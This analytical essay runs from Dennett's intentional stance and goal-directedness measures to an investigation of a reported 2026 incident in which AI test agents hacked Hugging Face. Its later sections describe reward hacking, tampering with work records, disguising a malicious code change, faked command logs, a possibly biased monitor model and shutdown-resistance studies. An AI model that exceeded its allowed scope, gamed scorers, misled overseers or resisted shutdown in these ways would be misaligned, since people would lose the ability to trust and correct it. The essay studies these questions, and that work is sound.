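Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to the chess computer helps to predict its moves, and in 1971 he left open whether it really has them. Interpretivism is the stronger view that to have a goal is to be reliably predictable by someone who attributes that goal. Dennett comes close to this view in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argues that beliefs are real enough to deserve the name as long as attributing them predicts behaviour well.

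Interpretivism is the strongest philosophical defence of top-down prediction. If it is true, an observer who has an interpretation that reliably predicts the agent has no further goal to recover, because her predictions were never indirect evidence of something hidden inside the agent.

If two goals predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, an interpretivist can also say that there is no fact about which one the agent has. She can dismiss the perverse chooser of doughnuts, who picks what he doesn't want, because on her view attributing a goal to an agent means treating it as roughly rational. The assumption that people tend to choose what they want then becomes part of what "goal" means.

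Most of the earlier ties are different, because further behaviour would break them. A man who wants a taxi and a man fending off a wasp behave differently once a taxi stops. "Reliably predictable" covers behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so an interpretivist who has seen only the raised arm still has to choose between the two goals. Interpretivism doesn't shorten the search for possible goals either, because the goal that predicts an agent's behaviour may be one that nobody has thought of.

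Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has found that description. Suppose a picture consists of 900 black or white dots. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with nine exceptions, we can instead give the rule for the stripes and the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so this description takes about 90 bits plus a short rule.

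His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have proved that an arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Anyone could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could instead predict the move by working out White's best one.

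The intentional stance greatly reduces the computation needed to predict the dots, though it is occasionally wrong when the chess program plays badly. An observer can use it only after guessing that the dots are playing chess. Dennett says that observers have to be "lucky or clever enough" to find the right perspective, and compares them to a codebreaker with a new cipher, but he offers no method for making the guess.

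### Two interpretations of one person

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson had already considered how to understand a speaker whose language is completely unknown. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, they argued that there will always be rival interpretations of what the speaker means, and no objective criterion to decide between them.

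Davidson didn't find this alarming. Dennett quotes him comparing two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, since both can describe the same thing differently. The same temperature is 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. This resembles the harmless ambiguity between reward functions that express the same incentives in different units.

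Dennett thinks the analogy makes the problem look too easy, because two good interpretations may predict different behaviour. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, but when they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Neither can find a pattern in his own errors that would help him improve, so each treats them as noise.

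Suppose Brown and Jones each predict 100 of Ella's choices between two options. They agree and are right 80 times, agree and are wrong 6 times, and disagree 14 times, with each right in 7 of the disagreements. Each therefore makes 87 correct predictions. If each always gives his prediction a probability of 0.87, every disagreement shifts the odds between their theories by a factor of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, towards the theory that was right. Seven shifts favour Brown and seven favour Jones, so the odds end where they began. Unlike in the taxi and wasp cases, the two theories make different predictions, but Ella's choices still don't favour either one.

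Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about whether Brown's or Jones's theory describes Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them would depend on the observer's purposes. He applies this even to a case where Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If Brown is right, Jones can treat his own error as one more wrong prediction, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

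This is hard to accept, partly because the scores count every miss equally, while a friend who wants to protect Ella would give far more weight to this prediction than to the one about the lobster. Dennett allows for that when he says the choice of pattern may depend on how dangerous the errors are. He also accepts that one theory will often win in the end, and that observers can reject a theory whose defenders need ever more far-fetched excuses. He claims only that a lasting tie is possible. Brown, Jones and Ella are imaginary, so the example doesn't show how often such ties occur.

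### Machines that play the same moves for different reasons

Realists about the mind hold that a goal is something in the agent that helps to produce its behaviour. On this view, two agents could behave alike for different internal reasons, and an observer might attribute a goal to both when only one has it. Their behaviour could differ when conditions change.

Of two hypothetical chess machines, one searches for moves that lead to a win, and the other looks up its moves in an enormous table of what the first would do in every position. Their opponent can predict both equally well by assuming that they want to win. The organisers then make stalemate, normally a draw, a win for the player who has no legal move, and they give both machines the new rule. The first machine begins to play for stalemate when it can, and the second plays as before. A realist would say that the second machine never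 had the goal of winning.

Dennett attributes a strong version of realism about beliefs to Jerry Fodor. On this view, beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as structures in the brain. Behaviour is then a noisy copy of an orderly inner process.

Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly without being copied from an ordered original inside the agent. He shows two ways to make a striped picture. In the first, a program prints ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, then adds random errors. In the second, it scatters black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picks a tiny strip of the picture at random and gives all the dots in that strip its majority colour. Blurred bands sharpen into stripes, although nothing in the process specifies a sharp edge. Similarly, natural selection produced wings that conform to aerodynamic principles without representing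 those principles anywhere.

The reply works against Fodor's demand for matching structures in the brain, but less well against the chess machines. Dennett admits that the two kinds of picture differ slightly, because the second process sometimes puts an edge one dot out of place, but he says it can be rational to ignore this and describe both as stripes. That depends on how the observer will use the description. An opponent who plays only by the standard rules can ignore the difference between the machines, but an organiser who plans to change the rules has to take it into account.

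An interpretivist can answer the objection better by appealing to dispositions, which include what an agent would do in conditions that never arise. Dennett compares attributing beliefs to indirectly measuring how the brain and body are disposed to behave. The two machines have different dispositions, so they never shared a goal in the interpretivist's sense. But this also means that no one could have discovered their goals from ordinary games. The observer has to change the rules and watch what the machines do, much as she had to change the discount in the two-state world.

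Kenton and colleagues build this idea into a definition of agency, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. By this definition, the searching machine is an agent and the table isn't.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation of how probable it is that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device reacting to its inputs. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead is purely reactive, but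 "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its numerical settings.

If both descriptions have the same prior probability, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) averages over all the goals on a list, and P(behaviour | device) averages over many possible rules for reacting. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent had one balloon as its goal and usually took a shortest path to it. Each move a device made depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The odds below follow from the probabilities Orseau and colleagues report.

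| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | agent, if goals can change | about 700 trillion to 1 |
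| The same path | device, if goals can't change | about a trillion to 1 |

The last two rows show how much the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. The behaviour is the same in both, but allowing the agent to change its mind turns overwhelming evidence for a device into overwhelming evidence for an agent. Neither description predicts the random walk well, and it counts as a device only because the calculation has no third option.

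A high probability that something is an agent is also little evidence of which goal it has. Suppose the triangle's path has a probability of 0.2 if its goal is the red balloon, 0.2 if it is the green one, and 0 for each of the other two goals. The average over the four goals is 0.1. If the average for devices is 0.01, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.1/0.11, or 0.91. The observer is confident that the triangle has a goal but cannot tell whether it is the red balloon or the green one. If only the red balloon fitted the path, the average over the goals would fall to 0.05 and the probability of an agent to 0.83. In this calculation, a tie between two goals makes it more probable that the triangle is an agent.

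Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective because it depends on the observer's prior probabilities and lists of goals and devices. The list of four balloons, for example, is very short. They also discuss using all possible computer programs as the list of devices. But some of those programs can run any agent's description, so every agent could then also be described as a device, with a description longer by at most a fixed amount.

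### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, it is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(action | goal, β) − log(1/number of actions)]

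The prediction comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent with the given goal, with β set to the value that best fits the behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

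| The mouse's behaviour | Best β | Average log probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Avoids the cheese 80% of the time | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The mouse that mostly avoids the cheese gets the same score as the one that mostly seeks it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding cheese so consistently is also unlikely to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score either, because halving β gives the same predictions. All four doughnut choosers would therefore score 0.33 for the goal of eating doughnuts, even the one who chose out of habit.

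When the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search a family of possible goals for the one with the highest score, but that goal may not be the right one. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to reach a target region beside a cliff while a wind blew it off course. They repeatedly enlarged the region, calculating the best policy and measuring its score each time. The score for the true goal fell because more policies did well at it by chance. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region, and a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

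They also prove that the measure can't always separate a means from an end. An agent that can affect its final goal only through some intermediate result will score at least as high for that result as for the goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese to feed its young would score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for feeding them.

The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. An agent that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about outcomes rather than actions. But if the observer leaves out the outcome the agent pursues, the agent may look aimless. The calculation may also be intractable for large problems, and it requires the observer to be able to try different policies in the agent's environment.

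Both measures show whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour. Even when the value is high, several other goals might help just as much. Like the opponent of the two chess machines, an observer who uses MEG learns only about the conditions she has measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could change the conditions, as in Kenton's definition, to see which goal still predicts well, or examine the system's internal workings.

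### How people respond to robots

A chess computer has no body, so its opponent can't predict its moves by imagining his own body making the same movements. A humanoid robot has arms and hands, so people might predict its actions either from its goals or by using their own motor system, as some theories say they do with each other.

*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that people represent what a human partner is doing even when they don't need to. In one experiment, participants pressed a key on the right whenever a green circle appeared on either side of a screen. When they worked alone, the circle's position didn't affect their speed. When a partner sat on the left and responded to red circles, participants were faster if the green circle appeared on their own side.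 A circle on the left probably brought the partner's response to mind, which interfered with the participant's own response.

People seem to find it harder to represent and predict the actions of ordinary machines in this way, which fits Blakemore and Frith's experiment with a robot's arm movements. Sahaï and colleagues report that the difficulty is smaller when the machine has humanlike properties. They also say the results conflict, probably because experimenters have used machines ranging from very simple devices to full humanoid robots.

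These experiments concern the prediction of movements, but people can attribute goals without predicting movements, as the chess player does. In 2019 Serena Marchesi and colleagues tested attribution more directly with the InStance questionnaire. They showed people photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, in everyday scenes, and asked them to weigh a mechanical explanation of its behaviour against one that mentioned mental states. People leaned towards the mechanical explanations, but also gave a substantial number of mentalistic ones.

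In Dennett's view, better prediction would justify the intentional stance, but people's preference for an explanation doesn't show that it predicts the robot's behaviour better. An experimenter could test this by giving one group the mechanical explanation and another the mentalistic one, then comparing how well each group predicts what the robot will do next.

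## Language-model agents and the motives read into their actions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People trying to explain the break-in had much more evidence than a photograph of a robot provides. Each agent was a language model that could run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next, and it wrote out its reasoning as it went.

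The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task identifies a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must use it to obtain a hidden string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the identified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 later took part in the break-in.

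Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand ExploitGym's automatic scorer rather than to steal answers.

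Others say the agents were trying to get the answers. The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken in to cheat by "stealing the answers", and Fortune (2026) said much the same a week later. In its technical report, published the same day as METR's, OpenAI also describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

### Agents that already had the flag

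The break-in began on 11 July, more than two days after the agents had learned how to get a flag without solving the task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says that they worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags. An agent that wanted only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. It would have passed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

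The agents held back because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another route. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag in the wrong way, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent that simply wanted the flag would seem to have no reason to tell others to avoid it.

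The agents' belief about the scorer was false. An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test, and assumed that the agents knew too, would see them ignore the right answer they already had and attack another company instead. As with Dennett's mouse, which might not have noticed the cat, the observer has to identify the belief correctly before inferring any goal from the behaviour.

According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents' activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate. Some agents tried to alter the target programs, others the records of their own work, and others the scoring itself. These efforts led the agents to search Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs and learn from them how the scorer worked.

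But the records of earlier runs might also contain working solutions. An agent that wanted a solution and an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would both download the records, so the download has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Having the flag doesn't separate these motives either, because an agent that expected the scorer to check its method could still have used someone else's.

Wijk and colleagues reply that many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's figures partly support this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. However, an agent has little reason to steal a solution if it is convinced that none exists, and the most reason if it thinks its task is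 merely hard. The 93% figure doesn't show which the agents believed.

The other explanations were easier to test:

| Motive or explanation | What it predicts | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| The agents thought the attack was part of the task | Their reasoning treats Hugging Face as a permitted target | Their reasoning often described it as out of scope |
| They wanted to do damage | They delete or disrupt things when they can | One agent had the power to delete or restart machines and held back |
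| They wanted to hide from people | They reason about how people might catch them | Such reasoning was rare and weak |
| They wanted to help one another | They do work that can't benefit their own task | Many did, though some had little to lose |

One agent's reasoning reads: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that attacking Hugging Face was outside the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages are hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the July Fortune article that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of its task, though they looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

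The same article quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the agent that held back, although that agent kept using stolen credentials.

In August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the break-in as an attempt to cover up the cheating. This is partly right. The agents did want to disguise their cheats, and at least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. But the disguise was meant for an automatic scorer, and the agents went to Hugging Face to find out what the scorer would look at. An agent hiding from people would have had good reason to stay away from another company's computers. The clearest attempts to mislead people included attaching a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code.

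### What the written reasoning added

The two motives predicted the same downloads, so the investigators tried to separate them using what the agents had written. They took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label every reason it found in each agent's reasoning, which could be more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
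| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts favour the scorer only slightly. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both of the first two reasons. The second label is also ambiguous, because it includes agents that wanted the records for something other than a solution.

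METR's conclusion depends more on a second pass, in which the model assigned each agent one main motive. It labelled about 60% of the agents with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues say that they had no time to check the labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Suppose the 90 agents in these two groups were really split 45 to 45. For the model to label 60 as scorer-seekers and 30 as solution-seekers, its rate of mislabelling solution-seekers as scorer-seekers would have to be 33 percentage points higher than its rate of the reverse error. Random mistakes wouldn't produce that gap, but consistently reading ambiguous passages one way might. The finding that the scorer mattered to nearly all the agents is therefore more reliable than the finding that it mattered most.

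Some of the agents' reasoning fits neither motive well. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later coordinated much of the attack, hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. It added that even failed attempts might contain "novel exploration" and that it had budget to spare and could help others. Wijk and colleagues say agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting.

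Joining the attack is weak evidence of an individual agent's motive. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined quickly. If nearly every agent joins, whatever its motive, the likelihood ratio between any two motives is close to 1.

The dispute is also partly about which level of goal to name. An agent that studies the scorer and an agent that looks for a solution both aim to pass the test. OpenAI's term for the behaviour, "reward hacking", covers both, since it means earning a reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend. The difference matters for preventing another incident, because removing solutions from the internet would discourage agents that are looking for solutions, but not agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

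### Who read the reasoning

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read them all in six days, so they spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. There were only a few candidate motives, and most of the effort went into searching the evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious change that had been given a harmless description, it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved the change. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled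 them on purpose, though they didn't catch it doing so.

Their sample also changed. They first had about 80 transcripts, then about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way will contain too many of the agents most involved in the attack. The final set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, and it covered a little over 90% of the activity there. Anthropic had a similar problem when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside systems. It says its first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts left out a set that contained the fourth incident.

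The record of what the agents did wasn't fully reliable either, whereas in the mazes the observer could at least be sure where the figure had gone. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would have been harder to find.

The agents seem to have been less careful about their reasoning. A search found no attempts to manipulate it, although a scorer with the full record could have read the reasoning too. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so training has given them little reason to disguise it. If so, the reasoning is useful evidence partly because training has not yet depended on how it reads, and this could change. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6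 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody is hiding anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average, so an observer who relied on its written reasoning would usually have missed what decided the answer. In the Hugging Face case, the stated concern about the scorer is more credible because it explains behaviour such as the warnings to newcomers.

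### Helping others or having little to lose

Some of the agents' experiments look like altruism. OpenAI shut each agent down after it submitted its work, so no agent could watch its own scoring. A few agents therefore left behind a program to send the others information about the scorer. Doing this risked spoiling the agent's own result and couldn't benefit that agent. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that it would never see the evidence itself but that leaving the program would be altruistic.

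Coordinating agents mostly recruited volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets, and some volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cares about others would volunteer in this position, but so would one that cares a little about others and a great deal about its own task. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask an agent with a good chance of success to give up that chance.

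The agent that had first proposed these experiments nearly provided such a test. It prepared an ambitious version of its own, then estimated a less than 5% chance that the experiment would help and perhaps a more than 20% risk to its task. It removed the program minutes before submitting. The agent put its own task first, though the experiment didn't look worthwhile for anyone else either.

The motive could also be obedience. Another volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they carried the habit over to channels it hadn't provided. An agent with this habit might describe it as altruism, fairness or duty, since people often give these reasons for cooperating in the writing that language models learn from.

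### Changing the instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold in some cases when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. These instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. The result counts against any motive strong enough to override clear instructions. It doesn't show whether the model was after the scorer or the solutions, because an agent with either motive might obey.

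To help identify an agent's motive, researchers could put two files within its reach, one describing the scorer and the other containing worked solutions, and see which it opens first. METR couldn't have tried this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

In 2025, researchers had already tested a motive by changing instructions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even though it had instructions to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as a drive for self-preservation. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade instead suggested that training might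 have rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more when the two conflicted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

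A model with an overriding drive to survive should have kept resisting, so the result is strong evidence against such a drive. The model could still have had a weak preference for survival, enough to make it resist when its instructions conflicted but not once the conflict was removed.

Palisade tested more models in a follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%. The rate varied with how clear and strong the instruction was, and with how much the wording evoked self-preservation. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, even though that part of the input is supposed to carry the most authority.

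Ambiguity therefore can't explain every case, but the follow-up doesn't make self-preservation the obvious explanation again. A model strongly driven to finish its task would also resist a clear instruction to stop. The greater resistance when the prompt mentions survival could come from a wish to survive, or from the many stories in which a machine about to be switched off fights back.

### Recovering a reward from a language model

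Other researchers have tried to calculate a model's goals without relying on its account of itself. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic language. The reward functions they recovered agreed with human preferences up to 85% of the time. They also found that different reward functions could explain the same model's behaviour, as we would expect from the theorems about the two-state world.

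Unlike in the maze experiments, the researchers here knew the goal of the training and could compare their answer with it. But a model may not have learned exactly what its trainers rewarded, so an answer that closely matches the training goal may still be wrong about the model's own goal.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It starts with a range of possible reward functions, narrows that range over successive rounds of evidence, and flags prompts for which the inferred goal isn't trustworthy. This is a sensible way to handle behaviour that fits more than one goal, though the goal it studies, avoiding toxic language, is much simpler than any the agents at Hugging Face might have had.

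A test of goal-directedness measures whether a model uses its abilities, rather than which goal it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues used a model's performance on subtasks to estimate how well it could do on a full task, then compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of their estimated ability. A poor result may therefore mean that a model didn't fully pursue the goal, even if it had the ability and understood the instructions.

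Researchers can also look inside the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective without being told it. Three succeeded, using the training data, the model's behaviour and a tool that breaks its internal activity into separate features. This is among the best evidence that an observer can discover a hidden goal, because the right answer was known.

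The features needed interpreting too. A feature that becomes active in passages about scoring might represent a wish to please the scorer, or just the topic. As with the poker player's "chance of winning", someone has to decide what the variable stands for, usually by looking at when it is active and what changing it does. Unlike someone investigating a real incident, the teams also knew there was something to find.

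### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught chimpanzees to use language. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compare those experiments with recent research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory to test. They warn that AI researchers could make the same mistakes.

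Parts of the METR report are open to this criticism. Wijk and colleagues say that agents "expressed great excitement" when they found the message board, and quote one that wrote "OH MY GOD!" Language models learn from human writing, and people often write such things when they discover something, so the words are weak evidence of excitement. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out many of the report's anecdotes, and the investigators suspect that it made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

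The report does better on the other points. It counts how many agents gave each reason, describes cases that don't fit, and lists the labels nobody checked. Its central claim, that the agents believed the scorer would read the records, also explains why they didn't submit flags they already had, warned others not to look at theirs, and practised faking their records. The prediction doesn't depend on whether "belief" is the right word for what was going on inside the model.

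Training might explain an agent's actions without reference to motives. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the main model. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, and training then made such behaviour more likely. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. This history gives answer-seeking a high prior probability, which may be why OpenAI and METR describe the same attack differently.

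An observer who knew only the agents' training history would have predicted that they would cheat on impossible tasks, but not that they would avoid looking at the right answer. To predict that, the observer would also need to know what the agents had read about the scorer. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover both the "motives" behind an incident and the training that produced them.
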